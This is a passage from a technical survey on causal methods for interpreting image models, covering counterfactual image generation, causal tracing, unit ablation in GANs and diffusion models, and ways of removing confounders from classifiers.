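TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a popular correlation-based score, gave a different answer. It finds a direction in a network's hidden activations that separates examples of a concept from other images, then reports the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class's score. TCAV gave colour a score of 0 on the unbiased bars but 1.0, the highest possible, on the biased bars. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably distorted the result. If most of the green examples are vertical, a direction that separates green from red also tends to separate vertical from horizontal, so a step along it raises the score for "vertical" even in a network that ignores colour.

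With street photographs nobody can redraw the scene, and back-door adjustment would require a full list of confounders. Goyal and colleagues therefore approximate g with a conditional variational autoencoder, which they train on the classifier's own training data. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from z, the class label and the value of the attribute. To estimate the effect, they

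1. draw a vector z at random,
2. decode it once with the attribute set to 1 and once with it set to 0, keeping z and the class label the same,
3. run both pictures through the classifier and average the difference over many draws.

The decoder learned from confounded photographs, so it may also draw a car when asked for a bicycle, and the difference in the classifier's response then includes the effect of the car. If z already contains the attribute, the decoder can instead ignore the value it receives and produce two nearly identical pictures, which will make the attribute look unimportant. Goyal and colleagues expect the method to reduce confounding but not remove it. They compare its estimates with the exact effect in settings where they control how the images are generated, and claim that it captures at least part of the true effect.

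### Deep structural causal models

The decoder in this method invents two pictures and says nothing about any particular photograph. To ask how a given photograph would have looked with one attribute changed, we need everything else about it to stay the same, including details that no one recorded. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) do this by building a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

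1. Infer the noise terms that, together with the recorded attributes, produced this image.
2. Replace the equation of the chosen attribute with its new value.
3. Run the equations again with the inferred noise to obtain the counterfactual image.

Their first test uses handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter. The experimenters generated the thickness t and brightness i from

t = 0.5 + ε_T
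i = 191·σ(0.5ε_I + 2t − 5) + 64,

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then they redrew each digit with those values. Take a digit with thickness 2.5 and brightness 183. Solving the second equation for the noise gives ε_I ≈ 1, so this digit is brighter than is typical for its thickness. Now set the thickness to 3.0. With the same noise, the brightness rises to 191·σ(1.5) + 64 ≈ 220. If we had skipped the first step and used average noise, ε_I = 0, we would have obtained 204 and lost part of what was particular to this digit.

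The learned model doesn't know these equations. It represents thickness and brightness with normalising flows, which are networks that can run backwards, so it can recover their noise exactly. For the image it uses a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder predicts an average value μ for each pixel from a vector z, the thickness and the brightness. The real image x differs a little from this prediction, and the model carries the difference over to the new image:

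x̃ = x + μ(z; t̃, ĩ) − μ(z; t, i).

Here t̃ and ĩ are the new thickness and brightness. The formula keeps pixel detail that the decoder alone would blur.

Because Pawlowski and colleagues knew the true process, they could compare the generated images with correct ones. When they increased the thickness by 2, the full model's mean absolute pixel error was 17.6. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness made the strokes thicker without changing their brightness, and its error was 31.8. The error was 41.6 for a model in which neither attribute affected the image, so the digit stayed the same.

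Which of these images to give a classifier depends on the question. Brightness is a mediator here, so the full model's pairs measure the total effect of thickness, and a classifier that responds only to brightness would appear sensitive to thickness. Testing whether the classifier uses thickness itself requires pairs in which brightness stays constant. The second model produces such pairs, despite its larger error. The full model can also produce them if the experimenter sets thickness to its new value and brightness to its old one.

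Pawlowski and colleagues also fitted a model to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The variables were age, sex, brain volume, the volume of the fluid-filled ventricles, and the image. Raising a person's age in the model made the ventricles slightly larger and the brain smaller, while the individual folds of the cortex stayed in place. These changes are plausible but can't be checked directly, because there is no real scan of what the person's brain would have looked like that day at a different age. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second scan some years later as an approximate check.

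The method requires a complete causal graph without hidden confounders, and a record of every variable for each image. Even then, different equations can fit the same data but imply different counterfactual images. A neural network may also fail to separate the roles of its inputs. For instance, changing the age input may alter a feature that the sex input should control.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

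Setting a digit's brightness to 220 leaves its thickness at 2.5, because the intervention cuts the arrow from thickness to brightness. Another way to imagine a brighter digit is to keep all the equations and ask what could have led to that brightness. The result is a backtracking counterfactual. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, compute it in deep structural causal models by searching for new noise terms u′ that stay close to the original terms u:

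minimise Σⱼ dⱼ(uⱼ′, uⱼ), subject to brightness = 220.

Each dⱼ is a distance between the old and new values of one noise term. In the digit example, a brightness of 220 requires 0.5ε_I + 2t = 6.5. Either increasing the thickness t to 3.0 or raising the brightness noise ε_I from 1 to 3 would achieve this. The distances determine how much each one changes. The new digit is usually both brighter and thicker.

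Feeding a backtracking counterfactual to a classifier would mix the effects of brightness and the other attribute, so backtracking is the wrong tool for measuring what brightness alone does. It is better suited to showing what would have had to be different for the network to give another answer. The usual method for this, counterfactual explanation, looks for the image x′ closest to x that receives the desired prediction. If closeness means small pixel differences, the search can return an adversarial perturbation, which explains very little to a person. Kladny and colleagues treat counterfactual explanation as a special case of their backtracking method. Searching over the noise of a causal model instead of over pixels keeps the result consistent with how the attributes normally affect one another.

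### Gradual edits and property gradients

Comparing two values of an attribute can miss what happens between them. Penzel and Denzler give the example of changing a young person's hair in an image from brown through grey to white. An age classifier may become less certain as the hair turns grey, then return to "young" at white because many young people bleach their hair. Brown and white would give the same output, so the measured effect would be zero.

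They therefore change an attribute in many small steps. In their graph, an attribute may correlate with the label in the training data, but whether there is an arrow from the attribute to the prediction is an open question, since the network may not have learned to use it. To find out, they edit a single image with a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise from it step by step. At each step the model estimates the noise e once without the text instruction and once with it, and the two estimates combine to

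ē = e(no instruction) + s·(e(instruction) − e(no instruction)).

Increasing the scale s makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. For the earlier picture of a dog, the instruction was "change the fur color to black", and s ran from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gave 92 versions of the same dog.

If Iₓ is the version at step x, out of m steps, the expected property gradient magnitude is

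E[|∇_X|] = (1/m) Σₓ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|,

where Penzel and Denzler approximate each gradient from the outputs at neighbouring steps. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. With only two steps, the score reduces to |F(I₁) − F(I₀)|, the size of the causal concept effect for one image. The absolute value makes a difference when someone averages over images. If an edit raises the output by 0.3 for half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the causal concept effect is 0, but the average size of the change is 0.3.

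Noise in the output can also produce large gradients. To test for this, Penzel and Denzler shuffled the order of the outputs 10,000 times, recalculated the score each time, and used a significance level of 0.01. The table gives their scores for the three cat and dog networks. The last two columns come from the average response to edits of ten images.

| Training pictures | Fur, one dog | Background, one dog | Fur, ten light dogs | Fur, ten dark cats |
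|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | 0.0060 | 0.0064 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | 0.0086 | 0.0121 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | 0.0089 | 0.0108 |

Fur mattered far more than background for every network. But for the single dog, the network trained on the original pictures scored almost as high as the two biased ones, even though its answer stayed correct and theirs did not, so the score must be read alongside the output curve and the changes of answer. The gap is clearer over ten images. All the scores were significant, even the background score of 0.00006, so a significant attribute is not necessarily important. The shuffling tests only whether the output varies systematically along one series of edits, not whether the edits changed anything besides the fur or whether the result holds for other animals.

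Correlation-based tests on the same networks gave less consistent results. Penzel and Denzler applied three tests of whether predictions depend on an attribute when the true label is held fixed. One test indicated that every network used both fur and background, and another indicated that none used either.

The skin-lesion experiment is the most convincing of the series because the experimenters knew which networks should react. They trained four types of network on data in which half the harmless moles had colourful patches beside them, and the same four types on data without patches. Then they blended patches into ten melanoma images that the networks had classified correctly, with five patches for each.

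| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

Every network trained with patches had a much higher score, and on average the biased ResNet18 came to classify the melanomas as harmless. The experimenters added the patches themselves, so they knew what the edit had changed.

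Penzel and Denzler trained eight types of network to tell young faces from old ones. After each of 100 passes through the data, they tested how the networks responded to greying the hair in a picture of one young person. Networks that had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, responded more strongly than those that started from random weights. This comparison is hard to interpret because two of the networks that started from random weights had learned the task badly. One reached an accuracy of 50.25% on two classes of equal size, which is no better than guessing, so there was little reason to expect it to respond to hair. DenseNet121's sensitivity to hair rose and fell sharply during training, although it classified the original picture correctly after every pass. The result of a single test on a finished network may therefore depend on when training stopped.

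### When an edit counts as an intervention

The editor changed fur well but often failed on backgrounds. Penzel and Denzler asked it to darken or brighten the background without changing the fur. In one failure, the animal changed but the background hardly did, and in another, the edit replaced both. They suspect that such requests were rare in the editor's training data, and cite a theoretical result that a model can match the distribution of its training images and still get interventions wrong. They switched to a simple program that darkened or brightened pixels near the edge of the picture. At strong settings, the network trained on the original pictures classified some dogs as cats, perhaps because the program had also altered the animals.

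*What is causal about causal models and representations?* by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) shows that a causal model can become impossible to refute by experiment if we dismiss failures like these as not really interventions on the background. Under the natural rule, an action counts as do(X = x) if it gives X the right value, leaves every other mechanism as the model describes it, and creates no new dependencies. They prove that under this rule an action counts as the intervention exactly when its outcome matches the model's prediction. Every causal model that fits the original data then makes correct predictions about interventions, because any action with a different outcome doesn't count as the intervention.

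Suppose an engineer's causal graph has no arrow from background to prediction, but replacing grass with sand lowers the classifier's accuracy by 6 points. The engineer could reply that the editing tool must have changed the animal too, so the edit was not an intervention on the background alone. That may be true of a particular tool, but if the only evidence for it is the drop in accuracy, the engineer could use the same reply to dismiss any edit that showed reliance on the background.

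Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that no rule can avoid the circle while meeting four reasonable demands:

- An action that produces the same distribution as an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted outcomes.
- Whether it counts does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count at all.

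One option is to treat each action as an intervention on a single variable, even when a change to several would explain the result better. The engineer would then have to count the 6-point loss as evidence against the graph. This makes the graph testable, but a clumsy edit can lead the engineer to reject a good graph.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that sets the variable as an intervention. In a study of how smoking affects the heart, participants who take up both smoking and vigorous exercise have done more than they needed to set the smoking variable. For images, this favours the smallest edit that produces the attribute, but the edit that changes the fewest pixels may not be the one with the shortest instruction. Jørgensen and colleagues give a toy example in which the same causal model passes under one measure of simplicity and fails under another, and they insist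 that the measure come from outside the model.

Sometimes an attribute combines several variables with different effects, so the effect of changing it depends on which of them change. In another of their examples, heart disease has an expected value of 2 × LDL − HDL, where LDL and HDL are two kinds of cholesterol, and a simpler model uses only total cholesterol. From the original data, the simpler model predicts that raising the total by 1 raises heart disease by 0.5. The true change is 2 if the increase is in LDL and −1 if it is in HDL. "Background" may well be like total cholesterol. Replacing grass with sand changes colour, texture and brightness together, and a different patch of sand would change them in other proportions. The experimenter can study these attributes separately, or report the average over a stated collection of sand backgrounds instead of "the effect of background".

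Much of the practical remedy is to judge the edits before anyone sees the classifier's outputs. Someone should accept or reject each pair by written criteria, as the group would with poor-quality medical images. Penzel and Denzler checked their fur edits by eye and consider human oversight necessary for now. Measurement can also help. When only the background should change, the experimenter can paste the original animal over the new background and confirm that its pixels are identical, although the seam could still affect the classifier.

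An editing tool can leave traces that people cannot see, so the experiment also needs a control edit. In the invented example, the experimenter could use the same tool to replace the grass in all 400 photographs with other grass. Suppose 22 answers then go from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, to 312 correct answers, although there is still grass behind every animal. It is therefore better to compare the two edited versions, since both have been through the tool. The classifier gets 312 answers right with new grass and 296 with sand, a difference of 4 points instead of 6. To calculate the interval, the experimenter has to count the photographs whose answers changed between right and wrong across those two versions, which cannot be worked out from the earlier totals. Some bias will remain if the tool damages pictures more when it adds sand than when it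 adds grass. Repeating the test with a different method, such as photographing toys on real sand and real grass, would help to expose that bias.

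## Intervening inside image generators

A tool that edits photographs can change more than the experimenter intended. An image generator allows better control because the experimenter can read every calculation in it. Its computation graph, which shows the numbers that go into each hidden unit, is already a structural causal model without unrecorded confounders. To carry out do(unit = 0), the experimenter keeps the random input the same, overwrites the unit with 0 and recomputes the picture. Any difference between the two pictures is an effect of overwriting the unit.

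Knowing what the units stand for is the harder problem. The variables of a deep structural causal model are attributes that a researcher named in advance, such as thickness and brightness. But a generator trained only to produce convincing pictures has thousands of unnamed units, and a single tree in a picture may depend on many of them. The experimenter therefore has to decide which units to set together, what values to give them and how to measure the change in the picture.

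### Finding the units that draw an object

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a random vector z into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator fails more often. Each layer of the generator outputs a stack of small grids of numbers, called feature maps, whose positions correspond roughly to places in the finished image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, treat each feature map as one unit. If r is the output of a chosen layer, then

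r = h(z)
x = f(r),

where h is the part of the network before that point and f is the part after it. The image x depends on z only through r, so r must contain the information about any tree in the image. Bau and colleagues asked whether a small set of units carries it, and whether those units produce the tree or merely correlate with it.

They start with the correlation. A segmentation network, which learned from labelled photographs, marks the pixels of a generated image that show a given object. The experimenters enlarge a unit's feature map to the size of the image, mark every place where it exceeds a threshold, and compare the two regions over many images:

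IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region).

One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Two regions of equal size with that score share about half of their area. In all, 31 of the layer's 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

A unit can match trees without drawing them, so the next step is to intervene. Setting units to 0 is called ablation. Setting them to a constant k, their average activation where the object appears, is called insertion. For a set of units U and positions P in the feature map, the two images are

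x_a = f(r, with U set to 0 at P)
x_i = f(r, with U set to k at P),

and the average causal effect on an object class c is

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)].

Here s_c indicates whether the segmentation network finds the object at P, and the average is over random inputs and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the result by the object's usual frequency, which makes rare and common objects comparable.

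A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20, far too many to test, so Bau and colleagues give each unit a degree of intervention α between 0 and 1. A partial ablation replaces r with (1 − α)r, and a partial insertion replaces it with αk + (1 − α)r. Starting from the IoU scores, they use gradient descent to search for the values of α that minimise −δ + λ‖α‖₂, where the second term penalises unnecessary intervention. They then keep the 20 units with the largest α.

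Turning off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. Since only 20 units were turned off, chairs may also have been harder to remove than curtains because more units contribute to them.

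Insertion depended heavily on the surroundings. The experimenters set 20 door units at a single position in a generator of churches. This produced a door on a wall, with a size, material and orientation that suited the building, but no door in the sky or on a tree. When they followed the change through the later layers, the effect on the last feature layer was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. The average effect of the door units therefore depends on which positions are averaged. It would be close to zero over a set of pictures that are mostly sky, even if the units worked on every wall.

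The same method can repair a generator. A person looking at the images that most activated each unit picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws in about ten minutes. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of photographs, so lower is better. Ablating the 20 units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random units as a control left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random ablation. The FID was measured on images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement over all of the generator's output would be smaller.

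### Faithful counterfactuals and modules

*GAN Dissection* can only find objects that the segmentation network recognises. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018; final version 2020), Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues look for groups of units without using labels. They describe a generator as a causal generative model with three kinds of variables: the latent variables z₁, …, z_K, which are the random inputs; the internal variables V₁, …, V_N, which are usually the channels (feature maps) of one layer; and the output Y, which is the image. Every equation is deterministic, and they assume that no two inputs give the same image.

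A counterfactual replaces the equations for a subset E of the internal variables with chosen values and keeps the input z the same. It is faithful if, for every starting image, the unaltered generator could have produced the result from some other input. An unfaithful counterfactual may ruin the picture, for instance because a very large value saturates later units, or it may produce something new and useful, such as a familiar animal in a place where the generator never puts it.

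A simple generator might draw only a sky of brightness a and a ground of brightness b. If one latent variable z sets both, so that a = b = z, the sky and ground are equally bright in every image. Setting a to 0.9 while b stays at 0.2 is then unfaithful, because the generator can produce each value but not both together. If a = z₁ and b = z₂, with both latent variables ranging from 0 to 1, the generator can produce every combination, so setting a to any value between 0 and 1 is faithful.

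The group {a} is modular in this last case. In general, let 𝒱 be the set of all combinations of internal values that the generator can reach, 𝒱_E the combinations that the group E can reach, and 𝒱_R those that the remaining variables can reach. E is modular if

𝒱 = 𝒱_E × 𝒱_R,

meaning that any reachable state of E can occur with any reachable state of the rest. Any intervention that keeps a modular group within its own range is faithful.

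Disentanglement usually means that each latent variable controls one property of the image. Besserve and colleagues call this extrinsic disentanglement and find it too restrictive. Generators draw their latent variables independently, so properties controlled by separate latent variables must be independent too, whereas skin colour and hair colour are correlated in photographs of faces. Their alternative, intrinsic disentanglement, concerns the internal variables. A transformation T of the generator's images is intrinsically disentangled with respect to E if there is a transformation T′ of the internal values v that changes only E and satisfies

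T(g̃(v)) = g̃(T′(v)),

where g̃ is the part of the generator that turns internal values into an image. Besserve and colleagues prove that a counterfactual produced by setting E is faithful exactly when it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to E. The definition does not require E to correspond to anything nameable. A group of channels that changes the mouth and the hair together can satisfy it.

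They also prove that an intervention is faithful if it stays within the range of E and no latent variable influences both E and the rest of the layer. Ordinary generators do not meet this sufficient condition, because the whole random vector usually feeds into every channel. Researchers therefore have to find modular groups by experiment, and these are likely to be only approximately modular.

### Mixing two images

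The experiment that Besserve and colleagues use is hybridisation, which has three steps:

1. Draw two random inputs, z₁ and z₂, generate an image from each, and record the values of all channels in one layer.
2. Keep the values from the first image, except for the channels in E, which receive their values from the second.
3. Run the rest of the generator on the combined values.

If E contains the channels for hair, the hybrid is the first face with the second face's hair. Every value in E comes from a real run of the network, so none is extreme, but the network might never produce the combination on its own.

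Repeating this for many pairs gives an influence map, which shows where in the image the group has an effect:

IM(E) = E_{z₁,z₂} |Y(z₁ with E taken from z₂) − Y(z₁)|.

The calculation resembles an average causal effect, but it averages over many replacement values instead of comparing two fixed ones, and it takes the absolute value at each pixel so that opposite changes do not cancel.

To find the groups, Besserve and colleagues first compute a map for each channel. They smooth each map and mark the quarter of its pixels with the strongest influence. The marked maps form a matrix S, with a row for each channel and a column for each pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates S as a product WH of two matrices without negative entries. H contains K template maps, a number the researcher chooses, and W records how much each template contributes to each channel. Each channel joins the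 group of its strongest template.

Besserve and colleagues prove that factorisation recovers the correct groups in a simple network if each group influences some area that no other group does. An object in the centre and a background that reaches the border would meet this condition. The method is limited by its construction, which marks as many pixels for a channel with a faint effect as for one with a strong effect. It also puts two channels with the same map in the same group, even if one changes colour and the other changes texture.

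The experimenters applied the method with K = 3 to generators of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Generator | Groups found |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Background; face; hair |
| DCGAN | Eyes, mouth and top of the head; rest of the face; sides of the image |
| BEGAN | Hair; eye contours, mouth and nose; eyelids and face shape |

The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder, and the other two are GANs. To check the choice of K for the β-VAE, the experimenters clustered two overlapping portions of the channel maps and compared the labels of the channels that appeared in both. With three groups, more than 90% of these channels received the same label both times. Agreement fell considerably with four.

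Replacing channels in one layer of BEGAN did not noticeably change the picture, so the experimenters replaced the matching group in two successive layers. The FID between the hybrids and photographs was 1.02, 1.14 and 1.16 times that of BEGAN's ordinary output for the three kinds of hybrid. The hybrids were therefore not much less realistic, but this does not show that swapping hair changed only the hair.

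### Testing classifiers with hybrids

BigGAN, a larger generator, produces images of the many object classes in ImageNet. Besserve and colleagues combined two classes, for example by putting a teddy bear in a tree, where koalas tend to appear in ImageNet. The groups controlled different things in different layers. In later slides, *A causal perspective on reliable and interpretable representation learning*, Besserve (2024) reports that several early layers separate objects from backgrounds, while others separate shape from texture.

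Such hybrids can test whether a classifier depends on context. Besserve and colleagues gave four trained classifiers three randomly chosen combinations of koala and teddy bear, which they describe as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings:

| Classifier | Hybrid A | Hybrid B | Hybrid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Koala | Koala | Koala |
| Inception v3 | Koala | Koala | Teddy |
| NASNet | Koala | Teddy | Teddy |
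| Inception-ResNet | Koala | Teddy | Koala |

They conclude that NASNet is the least affected by context, but three images are too few for such a ranking. In a larger test of how often each classifier recognised one of the two original classes, Inception-ResNet, rather than NASNet, did best on hybrids made in the fifth and sixth of the generator's twelve blocks.

The larger test is a poor measure of reliance on context because it uses the rate for whichever original class the classifier recognises more often. A classifier that calls every teddy bear in a tree a koala would therefore get a high score. The three-image test avoids this by treating "teddy" as the right answer, but it requires someone to decide that the hybrid still shows a teddy bear. That judgement is doubtful for hybrids that mix the texture of one animal with the colour of the other. Before using hybrids to compare classifiers,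 an experimenter could ask people who don't know how the hybrids were made to label them, then discard any they disagree on.

### Cause and effect between two attributes

Changing one attribute in a generator may change another. Bose, Monti and Grover (2022), in *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*, use this to infer which of two attributes causes the other inside a generator. Their method, CAGE, works on the latent vector z instead of on hidden units, and it needs some images with labels for both attributes. In its linear form it proceeds as follows:

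1. Convert the labelled images into latent vectors, and train a linear classifier on the vectors for each attribute.
2. Generate a large number of new images from random vectors.
3. Move each vector by a distance α at right angles to the boundary of the first classifier. For moustaches, a move in one direction, z + αh, adds a moustache, and a move the other way removes it.
4. Measure the average change in the predicted probability of the second attribute.
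5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the attributes exchanged.

Writing m₁ and m₂ for the attributes, the effect of the first on the second is

GATE(m₁ → m₂) = E[m₂ | do(m₁ = 1)] − E[m₂ | do(m₁ = 0)],

and the direction score is

τ = |GATE(m₁ → m₂)| − |GATE(m₂ → m₁)|.

A positive τ favours m₁ as the cause. To check whether an effect could be due to chance, Bose and colleagues compare it with the effects of moving in random directions.

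In the causal graph inferred for StyleGAN2, a generator of faces, gender causes moustaches, goatees, baldness, rosy cheeks and blond hair, and age causes baldness. Gender and smiling are correlated in the generator's output, where 36% of the women smile and only 10% of the men do. But they are independent in the causal graph, and intervening on gender by moving a vector along the gender direction does not make the face smile.

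The direction score is harder to interpret. The intervention sets z, and both attributes are consequences of z, so the computation graph has no arrow from gender to moustache. The direction score may reveal little when CAGE reads the second attribute from the latent vector, which is one of its two options. Suppose the linear classifiers have weight vectors w₁ and w₂, with an angle θ between them. Before the squashing function σ turns scores into probabilities, a move of α along w₁ changes the second classifier's score by α‖w₂‖cos θ, and a move of α along w₂ changes the first classifier's score by α‖w₁‖cos θ, with the same angle in both cases.

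Suppose α = 2, cos θ = 0.5, ‖w₁‖ = 1 and ‖w₂‖ = 3, and the starting vector lies on both boundaries. The effect of the first attribute on the second is σ(3) − σ(−3) ≈ 0.91, and the reverse effect is σ(1) − σ(−1) ≈ 0.46. CAGE would label the first attribute the cause only because the second classifier is steeper. Bose and colleagues require accurate and calibrated classifiers, which rules out arbitrary steepness, but the score may still reflect how sharply the latent space separates each attribute. Their other option, classifying the generated images, at least makes the result depend on the generator's output.

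They tested whether the inferred directions were useful by asking people which of two edited images looked more realistic. In one experiment, both edits started from the same picture. In another, the edits started from different pictures and aimed at the same combination of attributes. The table shows how many of 300 judgements favoured the image made by editing the supposed cause.

| Inferred direction | Same starting picture | Same target |
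|---|---|---|
| Gender → moustache | 231 | 51 |
| Gender → goatee | 254 | 91 |
| Age → baldness | 281 | 56 |
| Gender → rosy cheeks | 183 | 97 |
| Gender → blond hair | 157 | 126 |
| Gender → baldness | 156 | 138 |

Editing the cause usually gave the better image when the edits started from the same picture, but editing the effect was better when they had the same target. This can help someone make realistic edits, but realism is only indirect evidence about causal direction. Removing a moustache changes a small part of a face, while changing the face's gender alters most of it, and this difference alone could explain the preference in the last column.

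Bose and colleagues stress that CAGE describes the generator, whose causal relations can differ from those in the world or in its training data. A generator is trained to match the distribution of images, and many internal arrangements can produce the same distribution. If z consists of independent standard normal variables, for instance, rotating z before feeding it to the network would leave the distribution of images unchanged, but each latent variable would now control a different mixture of properties. Besserve's slides make the same point in general terms and list ways to narrow the possibilities, such as restricting the generator's functions or using data from several environments. We need outside knowledge of biology to confirm that an arrow from age to baldness in StyleGAN2 matches a causal relation in the world.

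### Learned features in diffusion models

Most recent work of this kind concerns diffusion models. These run the same units at every denoising step, so researchers have to choose which steps to intervene at, as well as where in the network. They rarely set individual units directly, because one unit often contributes to many unrelated things. Instead, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a long list, and then change the weight of one feature.

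*One-Step is Enough* (2024) applies this to SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in one step. Switching on individual features changed the images in interpretable ways, and the same features worked without retraining in the four-step version and in the slower SDXL model. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that a one-step model cannot show how concepts develop during generation, and tracks them over time instead. *SAeUron* (2025) aims to remove chosen concepts from Stable Diffusion, and trains its autoencoder on activations from every step. It removes a concept by multiplying the selected features by a negative number and leaves the others unchanged.

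In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace how features influence one another in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model they ran with four denoising steps. They replace certain sublayers with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a sublayer's output from its input. They then freeze the nonlinear parts of the calculation, such as the attention pattern. With these parts frozen, the input to a chosen feature is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, plus error terms and constants. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight. For a typical feature in the image part of the network, the graph of these contributions has about 10,000 nodes, which they prune to the most influential ones.

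The sum is exact only while the frozen parts of the model don't change. Changing a feature in the real model also changes the attention pattern, so a graph is a hypothesis about what an intervention will do. Mazur and colleagues test this hypothesis by multiplying a feature's activation by a number α at every position and, usually, at every step. They then let the rest of the model run normally, including 41 later blocks that the graphs leave out, and judge the finished image.

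They looked at roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, enough that they could easily have found a striking example by luck. They say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. For ten of the experiments, annotators compared images generated from the same random noise with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which. Five of these experiments had three annotators each, whose pairwise agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was between 0.71 and 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

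One test examined colour priors, the pull towards an object's usual colour when the prompt asks for another. With the same number of features, those chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. This second comparison is the most informative part of the study because it compares causal tracing with selection by correlation. The colour result held in FLUX.1[dev], and a third model, SD3.5-medium, showed an effect in the same direction, though a vision-language model was the only judge for these two.

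A feature that is easy to name may still be useless for control, so *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats naming and control separately. It finds a feature by comparing a written description with the image patches that activate the feature, then applies the feature's direction to part of the picture at several strengths while keeping the other generation conditions fixed.

### How these interventions go wrong

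Setting a unit to a value that the network never produces may result in a smear, a flat patch of colour or a picture with strange side effects. Bose and colleagues reduced the stroke thickness in a digit generator trained on data in which thinner digits are dimmer. As the digits became thinner, holes appeared in them and the background lit up, which kept the average brightness the same. They regard this as consistent with thickness causing brightness, but the process behind the data would have dimmed the strokes and left the background black.

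Negative multipliers carry the same risk. Features in the transcoders of Mazur and colleagues cannot fall below zero, so a negative α gives the feature a value that no picture could cause. If an object disappears at α = −5 but not at α = 0, the feature's direction can suppress the object, but the model may be able to draw it without the feature. Increasing the strength gradually helps show where a clean change turns into damage.

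Distorted images can also cause errors in the segmentation network used to measure the effect. In an older bedroom generator, they produced spurious detections of concepts such as "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues removed these by excluding units whose most strongly activating images had an FID of 55 or more.

When several units share an effect, ablating any one of them can leave the picture unchanged. Suppose that a generator draws a lamp whenever at least one of two units is active, and that both usually are. Ablating either unit alone has no effect on the lamp, but ablating both removes it. Someone who tested units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. It is therefore a convenient simplification when CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, writes on its website for *GAN Dissection*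 that unit 365 of a church generator draws trees and unit 43 draws domes. Ablating only some of an object's units can leave a smaller chair or a thinner row of trees. Sometimes a similar object replaces the ablated one, as when windows turned into paintings.

How channels are grouped depends on the layer, the number of groups and the clustering method. On the β-VAE, matrix factorisation gave more stable groups than k-means clustering, the usual alternative. But stable groups are not necessarily meaningful. The DCGAN groups were most stable with K = 3, yet one of them combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, so a swap intended to change the expression would also change the hairline. The hybrid images from such swaps still looked good, so image quality would not have revealed the problem. An experimenter who wants to call a group "the hair module" should repeat the clustering with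 other settings and check, on new pairs of images, how much the swap changes outside the hair.

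## Removing a confounder by changing or splitting the training images

A picture of a teddy bear in a tree can show whether a classifier relies on context. Training on enough such pictures can also reduce that reliance, because the tree stops being a clue once it appears as often with teddy bears as with koalas. If researchers can't make such pictures, they can look for a rule that works equally well in every context, or give the network an artificial clue during training and remove it before the network makes predictions.

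| Method | Requirement | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Generate missing combinations | A generator that can change the context and keep the object | The edit changes the object, or the images look unlike photographs |
| Split the images by context | Splits that differ in context and each contain every class | The splits also differ in useful features |
| Install a shortcut | A label for the unwanted attribute on every training image | The network ignores the shortcut |

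### Steering a generator

A classifier may label a broom as a ladle because a hand is holding it. To prevent such errors, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, draw a graph in which an unobserved confounder C affects both the label Y and the nuisances Z (viewpoint, background and scene). Z and the object features F produce the image X, which affects Y. The back-door path is X ← Z ← C → Y. Choosing Z at random, without regard to class, removes the arrow from C to Z and blocks the path.

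The arrow from C to Y is doubtful if annotators saw only the picture. C more plausibly affects F, since kitchens contain both ladles and hands. Randomising Z would break the association in that graph too, so the method does not depend on the arrow from C to Y.

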